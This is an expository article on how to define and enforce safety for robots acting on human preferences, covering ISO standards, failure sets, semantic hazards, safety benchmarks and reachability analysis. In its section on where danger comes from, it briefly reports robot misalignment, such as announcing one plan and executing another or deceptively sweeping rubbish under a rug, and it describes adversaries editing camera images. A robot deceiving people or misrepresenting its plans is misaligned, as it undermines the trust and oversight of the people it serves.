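# Defining safety for robots that must act on human preferences

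## What robot safety has meant and what human preferences add

Robot safety is the branch of robotics concerned with preventing machines from harming people, property and surroundings. Its best-known standards cover factory robots, whose main danger is contact, so a heavy arm must either avoid striking a worker or strike too gently to injure. Robots in homes and offices can also do harm without touching anything. For example, a robot arm might carry a full cup of coffee across a table with a laptop on it and a person beside it. The shortest path runs over the laptop. The arm can follow that path without hitting anything, but a jolt could spill coffee into the keyboard. *Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation* (Lee, Guo and Kavraki, 2026) describes nearly the same scene, with water instead of coffee, and notes that a planner that checks only for collisions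 would accept the path as safe.

People follow safety rules that have little to do with collisions. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists three for a robot carrying a cup of water near a laptop. The robot should keep the cup out of the space above the laptop, hold it upright, and move slowly near the laptop. A robot carrying a dry sponge may cross the laptop freely. The geometry is the same in both cases, so the hazard must come from what the objects are. It also depends on the person, since an owner who is about to throw the laptop away may well prefer the short path over it.

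### Contact, force and stress

Robot safety has traditionally meant physical safety, as *A Survey of Methods for Safe Human-Robot Interaction* (Lasota, Fong and Shah, 2017) defines it. Under this definition, there must be no unintended or unwanted contact between a person and a robot. If a task requires contact, or preventing it is impractical, the forces must stay below the thresholds for discomfort or injury. Researchers have set those thresholds partly through crash tests, driving robots into instrumented dummies and abdominal tissue from pigs. They have also studied collisions with people to find the threshold for pain.

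The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) turned this into requirements. Its standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, describes two main ways of letting a person work close to a moving arm. With speed and separation monitoring, the robot tracks its distance from the person and slows or stops as the gap closes. With power and force limiting, the designers cap how hard the arm can press or hit. A 2016 companion document, ISO/TS 15066, added numbers, including the peak forces and pressures allowed on different parts of the body. RoboticsTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025) reports that the 2025 revision of ISO 10218 absorbed that material, and ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* lists a new test for the maximum force that certain robots can exert. These requirements protect the person's hand from the arm with the coffee, but they don't address the laptop.

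Lasota and colleagues also widened the definition. They describe a robot that works with a sharp cutting tool near factory staff and stops whenever someone comes too close. Nobody gets cut, but working beside it can still be stressful, and lasting stress damages health. They list a robot's appearance, gaze and breaches of social convention among the causes of such harm, and call preventing it psychological safety. They judged the industrial standards of the time too narrow for robots that guide tourists or assist the elderly. The scope has stayed narrow. Standards New Zealand's *ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025) describes the second part of the revised standard as covering industrial applications and robot cells.

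The standards bodies' general definition of safety is broader than their rules for robots. *Redefining Safety in Light of Human-Robot Interaction* (2021), a review of standards and regulations, quotes ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, and harm as including damage to property. The guide's drafters deleted "physical" before "injury", partly so that harm would include unreasonable psychological stress. Under these definitions, a ruined laptop counts as harm. The review found, however, that the safeguards in the robot standards deal largely with collisions and seldom with psychological or behavioural factors. The definition of safety also does not specify which risks are tolerable. For a laptop on somebody's table, the obvious person to ask is its owner, and a robot that must respect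 the owner's answer needs some way to represent it.

### The vocabulary, applied to the arm

Most of the formal terms come from control theory and artificial intelligence, and Bajcsy (2022), in *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, a dissertation at Berkeley, sets the two vocabularies side by side. The state, $x$, is the smallest set of variables that captures what matters about a situation. For the arm it includes the joint angles, the position and tilt of the cup, and the positions of the laptop and the person's hand. The choice has consequences: if the state leaves out tilt, nobody can write a rule about tilt. An action, $u$, which control engineers call a control input, is whatever the robot commands at one moment, such as a speed for each joint. The dynamics are the rule that gives the next state. Since a person can push the arm too, the rule takes two actions, one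 from the robot and one from the human:

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t,\; u^R_t,\; u^H_t)$$

A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that results.

To compare trajectories, a robot needs a number for each. Control engineers usually work with a cost and minimise it, while researchers in artificial intelligence usually work with a reward and maximise it. The two differ only in sign. The function that the robot optimises is its objective, and designers commonly build it as a weighted sum of features, which are measurable aspects of behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the arm has two features, the length of the path in metres and the seconds that the cup spends above the laptop:

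$$\text{cost} = 1 \times \text{metres} + w \times \text{seconds above the laptop}$$

The direct path is 0.8 metres long and takes the coffee over the laptop for one second, while the detour is 1.3 metres long and avoids the laptop. The objective, which the arm minimises, is therefore $0.8 + w$ for the direct path and 1.3 for the detour, so the arm takes the detour only if $w$ exceeds 0.5. The weight $w$ represents the person's preference, measured as the extra metres of travel they would accept to avoid one second of danger to the laptop. With $w = 2.5$, the arm takes the detour because 1.3 is less than 3.3. But if someone clutters the table and the detour becomes four metres long, the same objective makes the arm carry the coffee over the laptop, because 3.3 is less than 4.

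A constraint works differently. It is a condition that every acceptable trajectory must meet, whatever the savings from breaking it. If the owner cannot accept any risk to the laptop, because it holds the only copy of a thesis, say, then the matter is a need rather than a preference, and no weight describes it properly. The states that violate such a constraint form the failure set, the states that the robot must never enter. A common way to write the set down is with a margin function $\ell(x)$ that is positive while things are well and zero or negative in failure:

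$$\mathcal{F} = \{x : \ell(x) \le 0\}$$

For contact, $\ell$ can be the distance between the arm and the person minus a small tolerance. For the laptop, it can be the horizontal distance from the cup to the laptop's edge, negative when the cup is above the laptop.

Researchers disagree about whether to treat the danger to the laptop as a constraint or a cost. Lee and colleagues keep collisions as a hard constraint and add the danger of a spill to the cost as a weighted term. Brunke and colleagues make the space above the laptop a constraint and enforce it with a safety filter, which checks each command and alters it where necessary. They note that such filters have often handled only geometric constraints, because the method assumes that somebody has already written the constraints in terms of the robot's state. "Do not hit the table" is easy to write in that form, but writing "Do not endanger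 things that water would damage" requires knowing what those things are.

### How people choose: the noisily rational model

A robot cannot read the weight $w$ off a person. It sees behaviour, such as a hand that pushes the arm sideways, and needs a model that connects behaviour to objectives. A perfect optimiser would be the simplest model, but people slip, hurry and misjudge distances. Much of the field therefore assumes that people choose better actions with exponentially higher probability. This is the noisily rational model, also known as the Boltzmann-rational model. For a person who chooses among actions $u_1, \dots, u_n$ with rewards $R(u_i)$, it reads

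$$P(u_i) = \frac{e^{\beta R(u_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\beta R(u_j)}}$$

Bajcsy traces the idea to econometrics and mathematical psychology, and first presents it without the parameter $\beta$, which sets how closely people follow their objective. Her later lecture slides, *Safety & Uncertainty in Human-Robot Interaction*, include $\beta$ and label it the human's rationality.

Suppose a person has a hand on the arm and can either steer the cup round the laptop or let it pass over. With $w = 2.5$, the rewards are the costs above with the sign reversed, $-1.3$ for the detour and $-3.3$ for the direct path, a difference of 2. When $\beta$ is 0.1, the detour is $e^{0.2} \approx 1.22$ times as likely as the direct path, which gives it a probability of 55 per cent. When $\beta$ is 2, the ratio is $e^{4} \approx 55$ and the probability is 98 per cent. The probability of the detour approaches 50 per cent as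 $\beta$ falls to zero and 100 per cent as $\beta$ grows without limit. These probabilities depend only on the product of $\beta$ and the difference in reward, so doubling every weight in the objective has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. A value of $\beta$ therefore means little until the scale of the weights is fixed.

The robot can also use the formula to infer a person's preferences from their behaviour. For example, it might start out thinking the person is equally likely to favour the detour by 2 or the direct path by 2, then see one push towards the detour. Its belief that the person favours the detour rises from 50 to 55 per cent with $\beta = 0.1$, but to 98 per cent with $\beta = 2$. A robot that sets $\beta$ too high will therefore treat an accidental nudge as almost conclusive evidence of what its owner wants.

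The exponential form is convenient, but it also follows from the principle of maximum entropy. Suppose an observer has watched several trajectories and knows only the average value of each feature in them. Many probability distributions over trajectories would match those averages. The principle selects the most uncertain of these, so that the observer adds no further assumptions. Bajcsy derives the result by maximising $-\int P(\xi)\log P(\xi)\,d\xi$ over distributions $P$ on trajectories $\xi$, subject to matching the averages and to the probabilities summing to one. Setting the derivative to zero makes $\log P(\xi)$ equal to a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, which is the exponential form with $\beta$ absorbed into the weights.

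This argument shows that the model is the least committal one given the features, but people don't necessarily behave as it predicts, and they sometimes depart from it systematically. In one of Bajcsy's experiments, participants demonstrated how to keep a cup close to the table. Most lowered it gradually, whereas the mathematical optimum was to lower it at once, and the model could treat their sensible habit only as error.

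### When the robot's learning is part of the system

Bajcsy's dissertation starts from the fact that robots around people learn while they work. Each push on the arm changes its estimate of $w$, the new estimate changes the next path, and the next path changes how the person pushes. Her central proposal is to treat the learning algorithm itself as a dynamical system. The robot's current estimate plays the part of the state, the human data play the part of the control input, and the update rule supplies the dynamics:

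$$\hat{w}_{t+1} = g(\hat{w}_t,\; u^H_t)$$

Engineers can then ask the same questions about learning that they have long asked about aircraft and drones. Reachability analysis, the branch of control theory that works out which states a system can reach, can establish whether a drone will get to its goal or hit an obstacle despite wind. Applied to the estimate $\hat{w}$, it can establish which values a person could teach the arm by pushing it, and how long that would take in the best and worst cases. If the arm initially assigns too high a probability to people not minding about laptops, it might need more corrections than a single crossing of the table allows.

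Bajcsy draws a wider idea of safety from this. Besides collisions, it includes what a robot can learn, whether it is aligned with human values, and whether it can optimise for human preferences. For the arm, this means whether it can learn that the laptop matters, whether the objective it ends up with is the person's own, and whether it can then find a path that serves that objective.

In her final chapter, Bajcsy concedes that the thesis dealt primarily with collision avoidance, and asks what the right notion of safety is. The question came from a household cleaning task in which a robot repeatedly misinterpreted her corrections and learned to carry coffee mugs at an angle, spilling the coffee. One anecdote can't establish how often such failures happen, but it shows a kind that the force limits in ISO 10218 would not catch, since a robot can tilt a mug without pressing on anyone. Bajcsy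 attributes the failure to the robot's hypothesis space, the set of objectives it can consider. If a person corrects something that none of those objectives covers, a robot that has to explain the correction using them will change a weight that was already right.

The chapter suggests directions for research but does not define safety. It proposes that robots work out which human inputs to learn from and which to ignore, and that they not pursue their own objectives too selfishly around people. It also calls for safety analysis to examine what a robot represents. For example, a robot may have learned to watch a person's hand during a handover but miss the orientation of the body.

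If safety includes meeting every preference, then a robot that sets a cup down slightly too far to the left is unsafe, and engineers can no longer use the definition to decide what to prevent first. It is therefore important to separate preferences, which a robot may trade against one another, from needs, which it may not.

### Two formal traditions

Two bodies of theory have tools for this problem, but they start from different questions. In control theory, the question is which states a robot can avoid forever. Someone specifies the failure set $\mathcal{F}$ and the actions that the person might take. The goal is then to find the safe set, which contains the states from which some policy keeps the robot out of $\mathcal{F}$ whatever the person does within those limits. A state can be outside $\mathcal{F}$ and still be unsafe. If a cup is one centimetre from the laptop's edge and moving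 fast towards it, the robot has not failed yet, but there may be no command that can stop the cup in time.

Decision theory asks which action is best when the objective is uncertain. The robot holds a probability $b(w)$ for each weight that the person might have, and picks the action with the highest expected reward:

$$u^* = \arg\max_u \sum_w b(w)\, R_w(u)$$

The two can disagree in the coffee example. Suppose the arm assigns a probability of 90 per cent to $w = 0$, meaning the person does not care about the laptop at all, and 10 per cent to $w = 2.5$. The expected cost of the direct path is then $0.8 + 0.25 = 1.05$, less than the 1.3 of the detour, so the arm carries the cup over the laptop. It would take the detour only if the probability of $w = 2.5$ were above 20 per cent, or if it could ask first and asking added little to the cost. A controller with the space above the laptop in its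 failure set would rule out the direct path whatever the probabilities, but the designer cannot determine from control theory alone whether that space belongs in the set.

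## Deciding what counts as a failure

Before a robot can stay out of the failure set, someone has to decide what goes into it. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) separates a person's values from their needs. Values go into the objective, where the robot may trade one against another. Needs, whose violation would do the person unacceptable and often irreparable damage, become hard constraints. The paper then defines safety as "the continued satisfaction of the human's critical needs at all times".

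### Values and needs

In symbols, the robot looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[R_w(\xi)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_t \notin \mathcal{F} \;\text{ for all } t$$

where $\xi$ is the trajectory that the policy produces.

The words "at all times" make the definition cover an action's later effects too. Bajcsy and Fisac illustrate this with a chatbot helping a child make popcorn. The chatbot tells the child to take a bowl, and a few minutes later the child puts a metal bowl in the microwave. The advice caused no immediate harm, but it led to a fire hazard that the words "microwave-safe" would have prevented.

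Under this definition, a cup that lands slightly too far to the left lowers the robot's reward but isn't a safety failure. The definition also explains why safety cannot be a robot's only goal. As Bajcsy and Fisac point out, if avoiding failure were enough, people could leave the system switched off. That would be safe for a coffee robot, but the failure set of a robot that brings someone insulin has to include states in which the evening dose is late, so standing still is not a safe policy for it.

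### Cases that resist the split

Suppose the owner of the laptop hates having the arm pass close to her face. It never touches or harms her, so her dislike is a value, and the arm should give it a large weight. But other goals can outweigh any finite weight, so on a cluttered table the arm will sometimes pass close to her face anyway. If she insists that she meant "never", a designer could ask what she would accept in exchange for a close pass. If she would accept one to stop her coffee going cold, the dislike belongs in the objective.

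The answer may be different for someone who was once injured by a machine and who has a panic attack when the arm comes near. Bajcsy and Fisac count psychological harm as a failure, so for this person the same movement violates a need. Discomfort comes in every degree between these two cases, with no obvious point at which a value turns into a need. Making every strong dislike a constraint would not solve this, because each constraint removes paths across the table, and eventually none would be left.

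People also accept risks to things they need. No arm can carry a full cup with zero chance of a spill, so a constraint that tolerated no risk would forbid the job. Suppose each trip has a one in 10,000 chance of ruining the laptop, and the owner accepts that risk. If the arm makes ten trips a day, the chance of at least one ruinous spill in a year is $1 - 0.9999^{3650}$, or about 31 per cent. She might well reject that yearly risk even though she accepted the risk of each trip. For a need that the robot must respect "at all times", the definition of safety therefore has to set an acceptable level of risk and a period over which to measure it. It also matters who bears the risk, since the owner can waive protection for her own laptop but not for a guest's.

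The hardest case is a conflict between two people's needs. Suppose one person at the table has dangerously low blood sugar and needs a sweetened coffee within minutes, but the only clear path for the cup passes over a sleeping baby. The robot must stay out of both people's failure sets, $\mathcal{F}_A$ and $\mathcal{F}_B$, but it can't, because waiting endangers the first person and moving the cup endangers the baby. The safe set is empty, and the constraints do not rank the two failures.

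A margin function would produce a ranking, but an arbitrary one. If the designer combines the two margins by taking the smaller, the robot compares centimetres from the baby with minutes until the other person faints, so the choice of units determines whose need comes first. Bajcsy and Fisac want a wide range of people to be able to specify their needs, but their formal model contains only one human, so it does not settle such conflicts.

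### The true failure set and the inferred one

Whether a close pass is a nuisance or a harm depends partly on what is going on inside the person. A failure set defined only over positions and speeds cannot capture that. Bajcsy and Fisac therefore define the true failure set over the state of the world, $s$, together with the person's inner state, $z^H$, which includes their beliefs and intentions:

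$$\mathcal{F}^* = \{(s, z^H) : \text{a critical need of the person is violated}\}$$

They call this set "privileged" because, in general, no single agent has access to everything the set depends on. A driver-assistance system can detect a collision, but a chatbot may be unable to detect that a remark has hurt someone.

A robot can act only on its own internal state, $z^R$, which summarises what it has observed so far. The inferred failure set, $\mathcal{F}^R$, contains every internal state in which the robot judges that a failure may be occurring. The requirement that engineers can actually enforce is

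$$z^R_t \notin \mathcal{F}^R \quad \text{for all } t$$

The word "may" builds in some caution. If the arm can't tell whether the cup is full, and a full cup above the laptop would be a failure, the arm should treat the situation as a failure. But this caution covers only possibilities the robot can represent.

Suppose the person beside the table has a severe milk allergy. The arm's internal state covers its joints, the cup's position and tilt, the laptop and the person's hand, but not allergies. The arm adds milk to the coffee, carries the cup upright round the laptop and hands it over gently. Its internal state never enters the inferred failure set, but the person ends up in hospital. A safety filter would not have prevented this, because its guarantee covers only the inferred set, and nor would better cameras, because an allergy isn't visible.

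The designer could add a variable that records whether each person is allergic to milk, with the values "yes", "no" and "unknown". If the inferred failure set includes serving milk to anyone marked "unknown", the arm will no longer serve milk to a visitor whose allergy it doesn't know about, but it will also refuse milk to every other visitor until it has asked them. The inferred set is now larger than the true one. This is less dangerous than leaving out a real failure, but a robot that does it for every food and every guest will not be very useful.

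### Four ways to specify a failure

Bajcsy and Fisac describe four ways a robot can infer its failure set. The ways differ in whether a need is shared or belongs to one person, and in whether anyone states it.

Factory rules cover shared needs that society has settled on and designers have written into the system. Common sense covers shared needs that nobody bothers to state, such as not being electrocuted. Direct feedback is what an individual tells the robot, for instance about an allergy. What Bajcsy and Fisac call need reading is the inference of an individual's unstated needs from their behaviour. Six possible failures of the coffee robot fall under these routes as follows:

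| Possible failure | Route | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The arm presses a hand against the table too hard | Factory rule | Force limits are the same for everyone, and a standard lists them |
| Coffee spills into the laptop | Common sense | Most people know that liquid ruins electronics |
| The arm hands a scalding cup to a toddler | Common sense | The danger is obvious to any adult |
| The arm serves milk to someone with a severe allergy | Direct feedback | Only the person, or someone who knows them, can say |
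| The arm sets the cup on the only copy of a handwritten manuscript | Direct feedback | It looks like any other stack of paper |
| The arm swings towards a person who panics near machines | Need reading | The person may not mention it, but may flinch |

The sorting can change. The spill is a matter of common sense until the owner says she is throwing the laptop away, and then her direct feedback overrides common sense. The taxonomy does not rank the routes, so a designer must decide which rules an owner may override. Most people would let her give up the laptop but probably not raise the force limit for her guests.

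Recent AI could help most where failures are defined by common sense. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest that designers could extract common-sense safety needs from large AI models by prompting them, and they offer some examples from GPT-4 as anecdotal evidence. It recognised the hazard when they described a metal bowl in a microwave. Given a photograph of a bowl in a microwave, however, it answered that this was generally fine if the bowl was microwave-safe, without identifying what the bowl was made of.

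A more basic difficulty with need reading is that a robot can learn preferences from many small mistakes but must not learn needs that way, and harmless behaviour often fails to distinguish the two. Suppose that someone always turns down milk, and the robot uses the noisily rational model with $\beta = 2$. If the person merely dislikes milk, so that refusing is better by 2 units of reward, the model gives a 98.2 per cent probability of refusal. If the person is allergic and refusing is better by 20 units, refusal is practically certain. Ten refusals therefore multiply the odds of an allergy by only 1.2. A robot that started with a 5 per cent probability of an allergy and 95 per cent of a dislike would raise the probability of an allergy to only 5.9 per cent. Watching the person drink milk would show whether they are allergic, but the robot must not arrange that, so it should ask them instead.

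### Where the danger comes from

*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks of generalist robots by source into contextual hazards, misalignment and adversarial actors. A generalist robot takes an instruction, usually in ordinary language, together with data from its sensors, and might cook, clean and do repairs in the same home.

Contextual hazards are situations in which safety depends on the circumstances as well as on the robot's physical state. They include familiar physical hazards, such as collisions, falls and excessive forces, and semantic hazards, which depend on what things are and what people do with them. For example, a robot should not serve peanuts to someone with an allergy or leave a blanket on a space heater, but it cannot easily work out either rule from geometry.

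Misalignment means that the robot acts against the values of the people concerned, or of society, even though its user meant well. The plan may be wrong, as when a robot decides to turn off a building's power outside scheduled maintenance. The execution may also be wrong. Sinha and colleagues describe a robot that correctly decides to pick up a bag of chips and then crushes them in its grip. In other cases the action doesn't match the plan. For example, a coffee robot might announce that it will go round the laptop and then carry the cup straight over it. Misalignment also includes offensive gestures and deception, such as sweeping rubbish under a rug.

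Adversarial actors are people who misuse a robot or attack its systems. An attacker might edit warning signs out of the camera images so that the robot enters a dangerous area. A guest might order the coffee arm to pour coffee into the laptop, and the robot should not treat that order as evidence of what the owner needs. An intruder could also use the arm's camera to read the owner's screen, which would harm her even if the arm didn't move.

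The crushed chips show how this classification differs from the one based on needs. They would annoy most people but not harm them, so Bajcsy and Fisac would account for them in the robot's objective, not as a constraint. Sinha and colleagues include them among safety risks, which makes it harder to say what engineers should prevent first. The safety metrics they call for would help somewhat, because they distinguish failures by severity. Their classification is more useful as a checklist for finding possible failures. The idea of a need can then help decide which of those failures become constraints.

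### From physical to semantic hazards

Sinha and colleagues argue that there is no clear boundary between physical and semantic safety, because semantic mistakes have physical consequences and judging a physical risk can require knowing what the objects are. They describe a spectrum that varies in how much the judgement depends on context and how much time passes between the violation and the harm.

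The coffee arm can illustrate most of the range. Crushing a hand is harmful in practically any context, and the injury is immediate. Carrying coffee over the laptop is dangerous only because coffee can damage a laptop, and the harm might follow within seconds. A hot cup at the edge of the table is a problem only if a small child is in the house, and an hour could pass before the child pulls it down.

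Failures that depend more on context often take longer to cause harm, as in these examples, but not always. Whether handing over a scalding cup is a failure depends heavily on who receives it, but if the arm hands one to a toddler, the burn is immediate. A motor loud enough to damage hearing is harmful in any occupied room, but the damage may take years to develop.

The two dimensions also need different remedies. Control theory already deals with delay, since a safe set accounts for failures arbitrarily far in the future. An engineer with a reasonable model of children's behavior could treat the cup at the edge as a state that may lead to failure. Context is harder to handle because it requires new variables, and Sinha and colleagues consider it infeasible to list every semantic constraint. They leave open whether one set of methods can cover the whole spectrum.

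### Robots that feel unsafe

A robot can avoid every physical and semantic hazard and still make people uneasy. Sinha and colleagues treat this as part of misalignment. They distinguish how people perceive a robot's behaviour from how well people understand its internal workings. For behaviour, they draw on two concepts from human-robot interaction research. Motion is legible if it lets an observer infer the robot's intention as early as possible, and predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the intention would expect.

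Legibility concerns the probability of a goal $G$ given the first part of a trajectory $\xi_{0:t}$, written $P(G \mid \xi_{0:t})$, while predictability concerns the probability of the trajectory given the goal. Suppose the arm is delivering the cup to the left of the laptop, but the observer initially considers left and right equally likely. The observer expects a nearly straight start with probability 0.5 if the goal is on the left and 0.4 if it is on the right, so seeing one raises their belief in the left goal to $0.5/0.9$, or 56 per cent. A wide swing to the left is less expected, with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.01, but seeing it raises that belief to $0.1/0.11$, or 91 per cent. The swing is therefore more legible and less predictable.

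The better kind of motion depends on the situation. Someone who has just asked for the cup on the left already knows the goal and may find the swing strange, but a passerby does not know it and can use the early warning. Sinha and colleagues note that developers have trained most large robot models to succeed at tasks, without training them for how people perceive them. It is an open question whether such models can produce legible or predictable motion. Explanations in words could also help, as long as the robot then does what it said.

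People may feel safe around a robot that is dangerous, or unsafe around one that isn't. For example, a robot arm may look reassuring because it moves in a smooth, predictable line, even while it carries coffee over a laptop. Perceived safety therefore can't replace the failure set. But fear of the robot belongs in the true failure set if it amounts to psychological harm, because that violates a need. Milder unease belongs in the objective as a penalty.

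### Written rules and how researchers test them

Nobody can list every semantic hazard by hand, so researchers have tried to generate the list from data. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) produced robot constitutions, which are sets of plain-language rules that an AI model consults when it judges a proposed action. They also built a benchmark, ASIMOV, to test such judgements. Generative models turned real visual scenes and hospital injury reports into about 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions.

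Sermanet and colleagues also used data of this kind to generate the rules, then refined them with an automatic amendment process that adds nuance. For the coffee arm, a rule against carrying liquids over electronics might gain an exception for sealed bottles. The rules are in plain language, so people can read and change them, which they consider a major advantage. A constitution works much like a factory rule, except that a machine drafts it from examples of common sense.

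The best generated constitution had an alignment rate, or agreement with human judgements, of 84.3 per cent, higher than that of constitutions written by people or models without a constitution. But a high score does not settle what a robot should do when two of its rules conflict. A constitution that protects both the sleeping baby and the person with low blood sugar would still need a way to rank those protections.

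A later version of the benchmark is smaller and more carefully checked. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) started from injury reports that American emergency departments filed in 2023. One AI model wrote a scenario and a possible action, and another criticised the draft until it was good enough. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth, and the proposed action is to tell her at once. The model under test must identify the likely injury and its severity, then judge how the action would change the risk. Five people answered the same questions to establish the correct answers. The benchmark has 319 scenarios in text, 287 short generated videos and 164 images that test whether a model respects a robot's physical limits.

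Jindal and colleagues tested the leading models of September 2025. From text descriptions, the three largest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic identified the likely injury with an average accuracy of 92.3 per cent. The top models did worse on questions closer to what a robot must do, reaching 74 per cent when judging the effect of an action and 66 per cent when judging how severe the remaining risk would be. Performance also fell when models were given video instead of a written description, with a gap of 27 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 per cent for GPT-5. Smaller, faster models generally did worse, which matters because a robot often can't wait for a large model to respond.

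The hardest test gave models a rule about the robot's body, such as a limit of 10 kilograms per arm, and asked them to point to the objects in an image that the robot could safely handle. A single point on a forbidden object counted as a violation. Models broke the rules in 38.6 to 75 per cent of cases.

Jindal and colleagues considerably reduced a robotics model's violations by training it, with only 200 examples, to list the objects in an image and check each against the rule before pointing. The trained model had the lowest violation rate of all the models they compared. The training also caused no significant loss of pointing accuracy, which matters because a model that pointed at nothing would never violate a rule.

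These tests measure common sense much better than they measure individual needs. Jindal and colleagues discarded scenarios on which human raters disagreed, which makes the answers more reliable but removes many cases where people's needs differ. The scenarios also come from injuries, so they leave out property damage, such as a ruined laptop, unless someone was also hurt.

A correct answer also doesn't show that a robot will act on it. A model might correctly answer that coffee ruins laptops but fail to detect the laptop on a crowded table, or detect it and still command the robot to move the cup over it. Sinha and colleagues accept that developers must rely heavily on offline tests, including question answering, because testing dangerous situations with real robots is itself dangerous. They see the central challenge as making these tests trustworthy enough to support safety claims. A wrong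 answer is still informative, since a model that can't identify a hazard when asked about it is unlikely to avoid it reliably.

Newer tests come somewhat closer to measuring behaviour. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) announced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark for models that plan a robot's task and direct a second model that controls its motors. It tests whether the planning model refuses unsafe commands, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when it is uncertain, but the announcement gives no scores. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* also reports that its planning model stopped a humanoid robot when a person came near and let it resume only when the area was clear. This tests behaviour, although the claim comes from the developer and the hazard is the familiar one of a machine too close to a person. A comparable test for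 the coffee arm would put a laptop under the arm's shortest path and measure how often the arm goes round it without being told.

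## Reachability analysis and safety filters

Suppose the arm is moving the cup straight towards the laptop at 1 m/s, with 20 centimetres left before the cup is above it. The arm can brake at 2 m/s² at most. Stopping from a speed $v$ with braking $a$ takes $v^2/2a$, which here is 25 centimetres. The cup is not above the laptop yet, so the arm has broken no constraint, but it can no longer avoid breaking one.

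According to Bajcsy and Fisac, the fundamental problem of safety-critical control is that an action that violates no constraint now can make a later failure unavoidable. A robot that checks only whether its next state is a failure will detect such a failure too late to avoid it.

The robot therefore has to stay within a safe set, a set of states from which it can avoid failure forever. As Hsu, Hu and Fisac point out in *The Safety Filter* (2023), finding some safe set is usually easy, since an arm holding a cup upright at rest can stay safe by never moving. It is harder to find the largest safe set, which gives the robot the most freedom.

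### The safety value function

Reachability analysis finds the largest safe set by computing how close to failure each state will lead. It starts from the margin function $\ell(x)$, here the cup's distance from the laptop's edge. Bajcsy and Fisac count a margin of exactly zero as safe, so failure begins below zero. The safety value function then gives, for each starting state, the smallest margin that will ever occur if the robot does its best and the person does their worst:

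$$V(x_0) = \max_{\pi^R}\; \min_{\pi^H}\; \min_{t \ge 0}\; \ell(x_t)$$

The last minimum picks out the worst moment of the trajectory, because a single failure makes the trajectory unsafe. The rest of the formula is a game in which the robot chooses a policy $\pi^R$ to make that worst moment as good as possible, while an imaginary opponent chooses the person's policy $\pi^H$ to make it as bad as possible. The opponent represents everything the person might do within the predictive action bound, including leaning on the arm by accident, so the formula doesn't assume that the person wants coffee in the laptop.

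The largest safe set contains the states whose value is not negative:

$$\Omega^* = \{x : V(x) \ge 0\}$$

If nobody touches the arm, its best policy is to brake as hard as it can, and the value is $d - v^2/2a$, where $d$ is the distance to the laptop. From half a metre away at 1 m/s, the value is $0.5 - 0.25 = 0.25$, so the state is safe and the cup can stop with 25 centimetres to spare. From 20 centimetres away at the same speed, the value is $-0.05$, so the cup cannot stop in time. If the person might push the arm towards the laptop with an acceleration of up to 0.5 m/s², only 1.5 m/s² of braking is guaranteed, and the value from half a metre falls to about 0.17.

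For most robots there is no such formula for the value, so engineers compute it with a recursion. The worst margin from now on is either the present margin or the worst margin from the next state on, whichever is smaller:

$$V(x) = \max_{u^R}\; \min_{u^H}\; \min\{\ell(x),\; V(f(x, u^R, u^H))\}$$

The computation starts with $V$ equal to $\ell$ everywhere and applies the right-hand side repeatedly, extending the time horizon by one step each round. The starting point matters because the equation also has false solutions, such as a constant lower than every margin.

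With steps of a quarter of a second, the braking arm covers 18.75 centimetres in the first step, as it slows to 0.5 m/s, and 6.25 centimetres in the second, as it stops. If the arm starts half a metre from the laptop, successive rounds give values of 0.5, 0.3125 and 0.25, after which the value stays the same. If it starts 20 centimetres away, they give 0.2, 0.0125 and $-0.05$. A robot that looked only one step ahead would compute a positive margin, but looking two steps ahead shows that failure is unavoidable.

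*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on these methods, computes the safe set for a model car on a race track. The car's state has five variables, including speed and turning rate. At higher speeds the safe region shrinks inwards from the edges of the track, because a faster car needs more room to stop or turn.

Such calculations become impractical for larger systems. With 100 values for each variable, a grid for a six-variable state has a trillion points. An arm with seven joints has at least 14 variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, so its grid would need $10^{28}$ points. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) puts the limit of the best grid methods at about six continuous variables. For larger systems, researchers train neural networks to approximate $V$. The networks can handle many more variables, but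 their errors can give $V$ the wrong sign, so that an unsafe state is classified as safe.

### More failures, fewer safe states

So far the arm has been free to brake hard. Now suppose that braking at more than 0.5 m/s² spills the coffee, and that a spill anywhere counts as a failure. The state must then also record whether the coffee has spilled. At 1 m/s the arm needs a full metre to stop without spilling. Half a metre from the laptop, it would have to brake at 1 m/s² or more to keep the cup from passing over the laptop, and that would spill the coffee. Failure is therefore unavoidable from this position and speed, which were safe with the same motors before spills counted as failures.

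In general, adding failures can only remove states from the safe set, because any policy that avoids a larger failure set also avoids every smaller set inside it. In this case, the highest safe speed at half a metre falls from about 1.41 m/s to 0.71 m/s. Each requirement a designer adds, whether about laptops, spills or frightened guests, restricts what the robot can do, often long before the failure would occur. For example, an arm that must not spill has to start slowing down a metre from the laptop.

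Designers also cannot compute a safe set for each failure separately and keep the states that belong to all of them. Half a metre from the laptop, the arm could avoid it by braking hard, or avoid a spill by gliding on at a steady speed, but it cannot do both. That state is therefore in the safe set for each failure alone, but not in the safe set for both together. The calculation has to consider all the failures at once, which designers can do by taking the smallest of the separate margins as $\ell$. The sign of $V$ then correctly indicates whether the robot can avoid them all.

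### Control barrier functions

A robot that used its full freedom would carry the cup at 1 m/s until it was exactly a metre from the laptop and only then start braking. Control barrier functions offer a way to intervene more gradually. A control barrier function $h(x)$ is zero or positive on a safe set and negative outside it, and in every state of that set the robot must have some action that satisfies

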